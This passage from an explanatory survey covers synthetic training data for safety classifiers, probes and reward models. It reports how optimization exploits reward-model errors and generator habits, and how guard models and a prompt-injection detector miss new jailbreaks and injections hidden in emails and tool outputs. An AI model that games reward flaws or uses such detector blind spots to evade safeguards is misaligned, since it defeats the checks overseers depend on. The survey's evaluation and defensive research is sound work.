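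Lal and colleagues conclude that automatic methods still need considerable human help to discover new attacks, though their percentages apply to the older generators they tested. Checkervarty's more recent red-teaming of probes also depended on human guidance. Most of the gain for instruction-following disappeared when nobody told the attacker which kinds of conversation to try.

### Describing a blind spot before generating for it

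People can supply that guidance by finding an error and explaining it. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to test their probe for high-stakes conversations. The probe flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". They also traced some missed cases to their generated data, where phrases such as "minor wound" appeared so often in low-stakes examples that they lowered the probe's scores for serious messages too. Once a developer can describe such a fault, a generator can write examples that correct it.

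Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, turned this into a procedure and measured the result. They looked for confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 65%. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and whether a passage answers a question. None concerns safety. The procedure has five steps:

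1. Software makes small changes to the words or letters of validation examples, and the researchers collect the confident errors that result.
2. A crowdworker or GPT-3.5 Turbo reads an original and its altered version and writes a hypothesis about what misled the classifier, such as an unusual synonym for "sad".
3. The same person or model proposes a different pattern that might also mislead it.
4. People or the model write new labelled examples to fit the hypotheses.
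5. The researchers add these to the training data, which grows by 2%, and retrain.

Adding GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by an average of 23% across two classifiers, three tasks and two ways of altering text, and adding the crowdworkers' examples reduced them by 22%. When the researchers instead added the discovered errors themselves with correct labels, within the same 2% limit, confident errors fell by only 7–9%, so generalizing from an error was more useful than correcting it. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than a point, so the benefit was almost entirely on altered text.

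The crowdworkers cost $1,072 and the model cost $46. The crowdworkers did better on average at comparing sentences, and one noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which the model missed. But several misunderstood the question-answering task, and in one test their examples increased the number of confident errors by 5%.

A smaller experiment tested what happens when the description is exactly right. Lippmann and colleagues created blind spots in a simple classifier by removing film reviews that contained chosen positive or negative words. They described the gaps themselves and had a language model write reviews to fill them. Confident errors fell by 74–81%. In a control classifier that had lost a similar number of reviews at random, the same treatment reduced them by 31%. So the generator could fill a gap well once someone had described it. But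 errors also fell by 55% in a classifier that had lost no reviews, so the new reviews had some general benefit.

### Real traffic in OpenAI's 2022 moderation system

Developers who already run a service can search its traffic for the classifier's errors, so they don't have to imagine the inputs themselves. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and detailed account of this approach, describing the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service.

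Public datasets contained almost nothing on self-harm, so the developers had GPT-3 write posts from prompts with randomly chosen details, such as who was speaking, when the events happened and how good the spelling was. People labelled these synthetic posts, and the developers trained the first version of the classifier on them.

The developers then used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which real messages people label next. The system masked personal information in a large random sample of traffic and scored every message. It then selected some messages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

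Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random selection over three rounds, choosing about 2,000 messages per round from 500,000. Self-harm made up 0.09% of the messages selected at random and 1.85% of those chosen by active learning, or about 2 and 37 messages in a batch of 2,000. Across the eight categories, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many undesired messages as random selection did.

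If the classifier gives a harmful message a score near 0, active learning can pick it up only through random selection, because the message is neither high-scoring nor uncertain. For a kind of harmful message that makes up 1 in 20,000 messages, people would have to read about 60,000 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing a single example. Active learning is therefore much better at finding more examples of the kinds of harmful message the classifier partly recognizes than at discovering kinds it misses completely.

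The developers also found weaknesses by hand. An early version gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. It also treated "black" as a sign of hate even in a sentence about cats. To correct these errors, they produced 69,000 examples, many from templates that combined an insult with either a group of people or an object such as a blanket. On real traffic, the area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.42 to 0.55.

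Real examples raised it much further, to 0.84. The next table shows the area averaged over all eight categories, again measured on real traffic. The right-hand column shows the results after adding a technique that uses unlabeled real messages. Part of the model learns to distinguish public text from OpenAI's traffic, and the rest learns to represent the two so similarly that the first part can't tell them apart.

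| Labelled training data | Ordinary training | With 100,000 unlabelled real messages |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Plus 60,000 real examples | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The 60,000 real examples improved the average more than three times as much as the 69,000 synthetic ones. For self-harm, the synthetic examples raised the area from 0.06 to 0.09, and the real ones raised it to 0.62. Unlabelled messages alone helped more than the synthetic examples, which made no difference to the average once the developers used the unlabelled messages.

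This isn't a fair comparison of synthetic and real data in general. The developers wrote the synthetic examples mainly to correct errors about hate, so it's unsurprising that results on self-harm improved little. They also never trained on the real examples without the synthetic ones, so the table can't show whether the synthetic examples were still useful once the real ones were added.

Another experiment suggests that careless generation would not have helped. The developers generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones, and labelled each according to the prompt that produced it. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. The developers suspect that noisy labels help when there is almost no other data but do harm once there is a large, clean dataset.

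### A few dozen examples for a probe

A classifier can improve with far fewer than 60,000 real examples. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 conversations generated by GPT-4o, then fine-tuned them on small samples from the datasets they would be tested on, half high-stakes and half low-stakes. Before fine-tuning, their main probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 across six test sets, slightly below the 0.929 of a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on as few as 32 examples clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook Llama on the four datasets the samples came from. The researchers plot these gains but don't give exact figures.

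The synthetic data was still useful. When there were few real examples, a probe trained first on the synthetic conversations did far better than one trained only on the real examples. This advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew, but was still present with 256, the largest number tested.

Fine-tuning on real examples after the synthetic ones worked a little better than mixing the two, even when the researchers repeated each real example five times to give it more weight. The car detectors in the robotics section also trained on synthetic images first and then on real photographs.

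Adding 32 real examples may help less elsewhere. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so some of the "real" examples were real only in that they matched the test data. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-4o labels high stakes in each dataset. The results also cover only the datasets that supplied examples. The probes had done worse than nearly every other classifier on a collection of mental health posts, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiment doesn't show whether real examples from other datasets would help there.

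Real examples can also improve a classifier when they are used only to filter synthetic training data. Ilin and colleagues generated variations on ToxicChat messages. Training on 100,000 of them raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.44 to 0.67, but training on a million raised it only to 0.56. They then compared the generated messages with real validation messages and kept the generated ones with an embedding similarity of at least 0.6. Training on this smaller set raised the area to 0.79 and F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. Part of the gain may come from using fewer examples, since 100,000 unfiltered ones had already beaten a million. This kind of filter also removes anything unlike the real sample, including rare kinds of harm that the sample lacks.

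### What real examples cost

Collecting thirty-two examples can take a lot of labelling, because half of them must be positive. At the rates in OpenAI's traffic, finding 16 messages about self-harm would mean labelling about 17,800 random messages, or about 865 chosen by active learning. Active learning needs a working classifier to choose the messages, and the 16 it finds will tend to be ones that this classifier already rates as possible self-harm.

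Markov and colleagues held regular meetings to settle borderline cases and rewrote their labelling instructions as disagreements came up. Simple agreement between labellers and auditors was a poor measure of label quality, because nearly all messages are harmless and two careless people will agree on most of them. They instead audited messages that were labelled as undesired or that the classifier scored above 50%. To find wrong labels, they trained a model on each half of the data and used it to score the other half. They then checked a sample of the messages where the model disagreed with the label, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled all of those messages. Using a language model as the judge takes much less work. GPT-4o labelled each of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets in a few minutes, although the classifier then inherits its mistakes.

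Using real examples also raises privacy problems that more spending can't fully solve. OpenAI masked personal details before anyone labelled the messages, but still could not release its production test set for privacy and legal reasons, so other researchers can't repeat the comparison between synthetic and real examples on the same data.

Real examples also arrive late. A company has no examples from its own traffic before it launches a product, and it has few examples of a new kind of misuse until people start attempting it. Each round of active learning then takes more time to collect and label examples and retrain the classifier. Until that is done, the classifier keeps making the errors that the round is meant to fix.

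## Synthetic preference data for reward models

A language model can write the replies in a preference pair, decide which is better, or both. The two roles introduce different errors, and training another model on the reward model's scores can make a rare error common.

### Learning from pairs

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It converts the scores of two replies into the probability that one beats the other:

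P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, as in the formula for probes. Training minimizes the average of

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Suppose the model gives the chosen reply a score of 2 and the rejected reply a 1. The probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If the chosen reply leads by 3 points, the loss is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly.

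Only the difference between the two replies' scores matters, so adding 10 points to every score changes nothing. Any quality the replies share cancels out, so two equally accurate replies can't teach the reward model to value accuracy. The reward model learns from whatever differs between the replies, which may be the style of the model that wrote them.

Suppose a strong model writes all the chosen replies and uses bold type in 90% of them, while a weak model writes all the rejected replies and uses bold type in 20%. If the two models write independently, 72% of pairs have bold type only in the chosen reply, and 2% have it only in the rejected reply. A reward model can then reduce its average loss from 0.69 to 0.27 without learning anything about quality, by awarding 3.6 points for bold type and ignoring everything else.

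Developers make synthetic pairs in several ways, and each leaves a different opening for such shortcuts:

| How developers make the pair | What decides the label | Gap from the generator | Gap from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger and a weaker model each write a reply | Which model wrote it | Every habit that differs between the two models | No judge, so a better reply from the weaker model gets the wrong label |
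| One model writes several replies | A judge's ranking | Kinds of reply that the model never writes | The judge's tastes and factual mistakes |
| A model edits a reply to add a fault | The editing instruction | Traces of editing on one side only | No judge, so nobody checks that the edit made the reply worse |
| A small network alters the replies' embeddings | The label of the original pair | Anything far from the original pairs | Errors in the original labels |

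### A stronger and a weaker generator

In the cheapest method, a developer sends each prompt to a large and a small model from the same family and, without using a judge, marks the large model's reply as preferred. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and found a systematic bias.

Their argument concerns any feature of a reply that should not affect the preference, such as bold type. If the stronger model's replies have the feature with probability p₁ and the weaker model's with probability p₂, a classifier that sees only this feature can pick the preferred reply with accuracy

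accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p₁ − p₂|

In the example above, this is 85%. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the models still differ in the same ways. Checking the dataset as a whole can also miss the problem. If the stronger model uses bold type 40 percentage points more often in maths and 40 points less often in coding, bold type looks useless overall but predicts the label with 70% accuracy within each subject.

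Drawing each pair from a larger pool of models replaces p₁ − p₂ with its average over many pairs. This partly cancels habits that point in different directions, but not those that strong models share, such as writing longer replies.

Curci and colleagues found large differences of this kind. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer reply than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs. Two OLMo 2 models wrote replies of similar length, but a classifier that saw only 11 formatting features of their answers to maths problems told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83. For another pair of models, the AUROC was 1.

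The researchers then trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies a loss like the one above directly to the language model and needs no separate reward model. They took prompts from an existing dataset, in which many models had written the replies and a judge had ranked them, and replaced the replies. They also built a set with nine generators, sorted into three tiers by their scores on tests of instruction-following, maths and coding. Each pair came from two different tiers, so the middle tier wrote both preferred and rejected replies. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

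| Model trained | One pair of generators (average of five pairs) | Nine generators, no judge | Many generators, ranked by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine generators helped three of the four models, but closed only 16% to 39% of their gap to the judge-labelled data. Most of the gain came from one instruction-following benchmark, which was also one of the three tests used to sort the generators, so the sorting may have selected for that skill in addition to any benefit from variety. In another test, with seven generators chosen by size alone, three of the four models again beat the single-pair average, but by less than half a point each. These results are modest evidence that variety helps, much as fine-tuning on several sources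 instead of one partly helps.

None of this involved a separate reward model. The formula describes the dataset, so any model trained on it could learn the shortcut, and a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss could likewise lower its loss by using it. The benchmark changes in the table don't show how much accuracy such a reward model would lose. Curci and colleagues also did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so their evidence that these differences caused the poor results is indirect.

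### One generator and a judge

If the same model writes both replies, its habits appear equally often in each before a judge chooses between them. The reward model therefore can't predict the label by recognizing which model wrote a reply. The judge's choices determine which features predict the label, so the judge's preferences matter more.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the judge is related to the generator. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

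The leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average win rate that two judges give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 10/50, or 20%. The score is the mean of GPT-4o's excess for its student and Gemini's excess for its own.

With Mistral 7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, the score was 23.6%. It was 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the generators, and 2.8% when they came from an older series by the same developers. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero for both student models tested. The score measures only disagreement between judges, so it doesn't indicate which judge is closer to human opinion.

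The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' text, but a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote a reply was 82% accurate. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the replies to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style therefore seems to account for much of the effect.

One experiment is closer to how developers make preference data. The large models only judged pairs of replies, and the student learned from these verdicts through DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, so a judge's preferences can pass to a student through labels alone, but less strongly than through text. A reward model trained on such verdicts would probably learn some of the same preferences, although Li, Sun and colleagues did not train one.

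### Giving the judge more information

A judge can also prefer the wrong reply because it doesn't know the facts. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Anyprefer*, addressed this by giving the judge external tools. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model that the developer wants to improve writes five replies to a prompt.
2. GPT-4o ranks them with the help of tools. For text, these are a web search engine and an existing reward model. For images, they include programs that detect and describe objects.
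3. The best and worst replies become a pair, and a language model grades the pair's quality.
4. If the grade is too low, the system rewrites the prompts for the generator and the judge and tries again.

The improved model can then write the replies for another round. Like Curci and colleagues, the researchers trained with DPO and then tested the resulting models. The numbers below are average benchmark scores.

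| Application | GPT-4o alone as judge | With tools | With tools and rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 56.9 | 59.9 | 61.0 |
| Images and text | 67.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Medical images | 23.4 | 25.2 | 30.6 |
| Robot control | 28.0 | 30.5 | 40.5 |

Tools helped more than rewriting the prompts for text, but rewriting the prompts helped more for medical images and robot control. In a manual check on images and text, the judge was right 67.2% of the time with neither tools nor rewritten prompts and 89.6% of the time with both. The check used only 100 examples per condition and did not test the tools separately.

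A search engine can correct a factual mistake but not a preference for long or flattering replies. In the text application, GPT-4o also graded the finished pairs, so any preference that affected its ranking could also affect its grades.

The medical application has a different weakness because its preferred and rejected replies come from different sources. Existing medical models could not write good enough answers, so Zhou and colleagues used the datasets' reference answers as the preferred replies and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The labels are probably accurate, but a model could learn to tell the replies apart by their source, as a classifier could with *Fence*'s real safe queries and generated unsafe ones.

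### Tracing biases to the training pairs

Even human preference data can contain shortcuts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four reward models trained on a widely used collection of preference pairs from Skywork AI.

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote replies to 100 questions to strengthen the feature, then rewrote those versions to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two versions, so both sides carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice was compared with the reward model's.

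Reward models and language-model judges disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance, but only about 15% of the time on lists.

The researchers then looked for the source of the errors in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one reply used a list, annotators had preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These imbalances can teach a reward model to value both features, but the size of an imbalance doesn't predict the size of the error. Lists caused far fewer errors than jargon despite their larger imbalance, because people in the new test also liked lists. Jargon may have caused many errors because annotators had preferred replies containing it for other reasons, such as their detail.

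To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither reply had a given feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected reply, and the chosen reply stayed the same. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, together with some ordinary pairs to limit side effects. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

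The average combines opposite effects. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so training them against these features overcorrected. A developer therefore needs to compare a reward model with people before correcting it, because people may share its strong preferences.

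This method also applies GPT-4o's edits only to the rejected replies, so a reward model could learn to penalize the editing style. The test partly controls for this by using pairs in which both replies are rewrites. But GPT-4o wrote those pairs too, so the repair may work less well on vague replies from other models or from people.

### Making new pairs without writing text

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) generates a reward model's numerical inputs directly, without generating new replies. Its method, LENS, starts with human-labelled pairs of replies and passes each reply through a language model to get its embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, reduces this list to 16 numbers. LENS adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers and expands them into a new embedding, which keeps the original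 reply's label, "chosen" or "rejected".

The main theorem limits how much this can damage a preference. Let r* be the best possible reward function, and let "gap" mean its score for the chosen reply minus its score for the rejected one. With high probability,

new gap ≥ original gap − 2L · (G·t + ε)^α

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The best reward function changes gradually as the embedding changes. L and α, which is at most 1, describe how gradually.
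- The expanding part of the network magnifies the noise by at most a factor G. The noise itself has size at most t with high probability.
- The network reconstructs every embedding with an error of at most ε.

A clear preference stays the same if the noise and the reconstruction error are small, but a narrow one may reverse. Tao and colleagues checked this with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs and found that 93.9% of the original orderings stayed the same, while the average gap shrank from 2.86 to 2.64.

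A second theorem states that the added data reduces the reward model's error once the developer has enough original pairs, which the researchers estimate at 66. However, the proof reverses an inequality. It requires

ρ · N^(½ − p) < 1

where N is the number of original pairs, ρ is a constant and p is how fast the reconstruction error falls as N grows. The researchers estimate p at 0.26, so the left side grows with N and the condition holds only below about 66 pairs. Random error from a small sample shrinks faster than the distortion in the synthetic embeddings, so the distortion matters more as real data accumulates. The inequality compares upper limits on the errors and not the errors themselves, so it doesn't prove that LENS fails with more than 66 pairs.

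The experiments support the method better than this theorem does. Starting from 1,000 human-labelled pairs, the researchers trained reward models and had each model pick the best of 16 replies. A separate reward model then scored the chosen replies.

| Training data | Helpful and harmless replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, small reward model on embeddings | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Eight times as much data, LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |
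| Original pairs, fully fine-tuned language model | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Eight times as much data, generated text | 1.93 | 1.23 |

LENS outperformed the generated text even though a reward model trained on over 100,000 pairs had labeled that text. LENS took 0.2 hours to generate its data, compared with 3.6 hours for the text. Adding noise directly to the full embeddings barely helped, so the compression step was important. LENS also improved results at every other size tested, from 100 to 50,000 original pairs.

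These results depend on scores from another reward model, which may share some of the biases described above. Like GRAID, LENS produces only variations on existing examples, so it is unlikely to fill a coverage gap.

### Combining human and model labels

In the largest of these projects, humans labelled a small part of the data and language models extended those judgments to the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million existing pairs, many labelled by language models, and kept 26 million after checking. It started from a cleaned version of the same Skywork collection that Bharadwaj and colleagues had examined.

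The process repeats a cycle eight times. People label a set of pairs, and the current reward model ranks them. For each pair, the system looks up similar unchecked pairs, with the number depending on the probability p that the reward model gives to the human choice:

number of similar pairs = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 · (1 − p), rounded up

Each human-labelled pair that the reward model ranks wrongly leads to eight new pairs being added, while one that it ranks correctly with 90% confidence leads to one. Several language models then label the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. Like active learning on real traffic, this method concentrates effort on known weaknesses, and it can't find weaknesses that the human-labelled set doesn't reveal.

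The researchers measured how much each kind of labelling contributed in a single cycle. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their result by 0.9 points.

Human labels also varied in usefulness. In a separate comparison, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points. The improvement rose to 1.1 points when people had notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines, run code and consult language models. As with *Anyprefer*, much of the benefit came from giving whoever chose between the replies a way to check them.

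Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs gave no improvement over the starting model, but a reward model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Swapping the labels on the discarded pairs and adding them back improved the scores further, which indicates that many had been labelled the wrong way round.

Checking also made the reward model less dependent on style. One benchmark compares right and wrong replies while varying which of them has the more elaborate style. An earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model chose correctly 88.9% of the time when the right reply was more elaborate, but only 42.1% when the wrong one was. The new 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly 97.0% and 86.5% of the time, respectively.

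On *RewardBench 2*, a newer and harder test, the same model still scored only 66.2% on judging whether a reply follows precise instructions, despite scoring 96.7% on safety and averaging 84.1% overall.

### Preferences that the pairs leave out

Giving each reply a single score also treats one preference as right for every user. Two users may want different answers to the same question, and pairs that record only which reply is generally better don't teach a reward model when to change its standard.

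*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adapt their rankings to the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a prompt to suit each reply. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. For each prompt, the reward model has to rank the matching reply above the other three.

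The best of the 24 systems tested was Qwen3 235B, a general language model prompted to rank the replies. It picked the reply that matched the stated preference 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best trained reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series, scored 49.16%, so training on 26 million checked pairs did not make it reliable at following stated preferences.

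But the reward model was much more consistent. When Zhou and Li reworded each prompt in two ways, the reward model ranked all four replies in the same order each time for 58% of the prompts, compared with 16% for Qwen3 235B. The reward model did better on ordinary chat (56%) than on reasoning (42%), where the replies probably differed less in style.

These scores probably overstate the problem somewhat, because language models wrote both the prompts and the replies, people checked only a fifth of the tasks, and some prompts may suit two replies equally well. The test also states each preference in the prompt, so it doesn't directly measure how well reward models serve users from different cultures or age groups who never explain what they want, and whose preferences may be missing from the training pairs. A reward model that often fails to follow a stated preference is unlikely to infer an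 unstated one that its training data lacks.

### How optimization finds the errors

A reward model can rank ordinary replies well and still be a poor target for training. Suppose that one reply in 100 contains a flaw that the reward model mistakes for excellence, so that it always scores such a reply highest. On a random reply, the flaw appears 1% of the time. If a developer generates n replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, the flaw appears with probability

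1 − 0.99ⁿ

This probability is 15% for 16 replies and 63% for 100. Selecting from 100 replies therefore makes a rare error the usual result, even though the reward model and the generator are unchanged.

Reinforcement learning can further amplify the effect of a reward model's errors because it changes the generator. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, including flawed ones that the reward model scores highly. The generator may then start to write kinds of reply that were absent from the preference pairs, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. Ilin and colleagues' generator drifted into producing mislabelled text in the same way.

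In the DPO experiments on single generator pairs, the trained models became about 27% better at separating preferred replies from rejected ones than models trained on judge-labelled data, but they improved less on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as the models exploiting the generators' habits.

Accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs is an incomplete guide to a reward model's quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse language models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on a reward model's scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on that benchmark shared a base model or had very similar training data, so they may also share errors.

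*RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that a reward model's accuracy on its harder test is a good guide to how well the model selects the best of several replies. High accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning, because the result also depends on the model being trained and the training set-up. The paper therefore advises developers to adapt the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own training instead of just downloading the model.

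In tests on five difficult tasks, replies chosen by the *Skywork-Reward-V2* models kept improving as the number of candidates grew, except when a small model chose answers to graduate-level science questions. The tasks have checkable answers, so the researchers could see whether a higher score meant a better answer. For tone, helpfulness or tact, a developer has to ask people to compare the highest-scoring replies, because the reward model's score will rise with more candidates whether or not the replies improve.

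## How tests reveal or hide a blind spot

A test can expose a blind spot only if it includes correctly labeled inputs that fall within it. Developers who train on generated data often build the test from the same materials, so a classifier can score well while the blind spot remains.

### What a shared source hides

A test written by the same generator as the training data tends to miss the same kinds of cases, such as the multi-turn conversations described earlier. It also repeats the generator's patterns, so a classifier that relies on telltale words still scores well. A second generator may produce different patterns, but if it works from the same list of categories, it won't be prompted for kinds missing from that list. Anthropic's held-out transformations had a similar limit because they presented the same ten questions in new forms.

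A test can hide wrong training labels if its own labels come from the same judge or a related one. Suppose a judge marks 80% of sarcastic threats as harmless, and the developer uses it to label both the training data and the test. A classifier that copies the judge exactly will score 100% on the test but catch only 20% of sarcastic threats. A classifier that caught them all would score lower, because the test would count 80% of those detections as false positives.

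Reading synthetic examples may not reveal that they lack variety. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of generated programs for students' work and rated the generated mistakes as more plausible than real ones. But two types of logic error made up 68% of the generated mistakes, and the real mistakes were more varied.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a shared source can inflate a score. Fomin trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on it.

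Some of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the label right by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy. That isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset with about equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts.

The ordinary test also failed to distinguish good probes from bad ones. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 2B both scored above 0.99 on it. Both were then tested on a dataset they hadn't trained on, made up of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of these attacks and the Qwen probe caught none. Not all of these datasets are synthetic, but the result matches the robotics prediction that a test resembling the training data will overstate accuracy and can rank classifiers wrongly.

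### Public prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 prompts written for the study. The paper gives separate accuracy figures for nine of the models. The recall figures below are calculated from its totals, and the ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts among the 145.

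| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
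| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Young concludes that all the models did substantially worse on new attacks, but accuracy exaggerates the fall for some of them. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a model that flagged nothing would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. This difference in the share of harmless prompts explains nearly all of the 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which missed most harmful prompts in both sets, but almost none of the 57-point drop for Qwen3Guard, whose recall fell from about 90% to 36% at most.

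Young says the models may have memorized the public prompts during training, which could explain the remaining drop, but that the results can't prove this. The new prompts were also framed differently, and Young acknowledges that they may be biased towards styles of attack that were expected to succeed.

Difficulty clearly matters, because results varied widely within the public prompts. Across all the models, the error rate was 9–28% on categories from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark. It was 57% on jailbreaks that other researchers had collected online in 2022 and 2023, even though those had also been available for training. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorization, a researcher could write new prompts that match the public ones in topic, framing and difficulty. A much higher error rate on the new prompts would point to memorization.

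Some labels are also open to dispute. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But at least one published example is a question that a harmless user might ask, and a guard model can't detect the intention behind it.

Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for the new set, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop. The margin covers chance variation among prompts like these, but not Young's choice of which prompts to write. The results are good evidence that several guard models have blind spots among these 145 prompts, but they don't measure recall on new attacks in general.

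### A perfect score and a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger drop. The F1 of a detector from the security company Protect AI fell from 1.000 on 50 items written by a language model to 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors, part of the JailbreakBench benchmark. They interpret this as evidence that the detector had memorized public data and couldn't generalize.

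The two benchmarks measure different tasks. JBB-Behaviors consists of 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on the same topics. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an AI system follow someone else's instructions. The card says the detector does not detect jailbreaks. A plain request for malware contains no injected instructions, so the detector was not meant to flag it.

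Fomin tested the same detector on several kinds of attack. It caught none of the plain harmful requests from two other collections, but it caught 74% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a secret password. The change of task therefore explains the zero without assuming any memorization. The detector did have a serious weakness within its own task, catching only 8% of injections hidden in emails, tool outputs and similar material.

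Protect AI's figures also suggest that memorization is not the main problem. The detector's recall was 99.7% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on, almost the same as on the company's original evaluation set. Precision fell from 99.9% to 91.6%, which implies that the false positive rate rose from about 0.1% to 9%, a problem the original test did not reveal.

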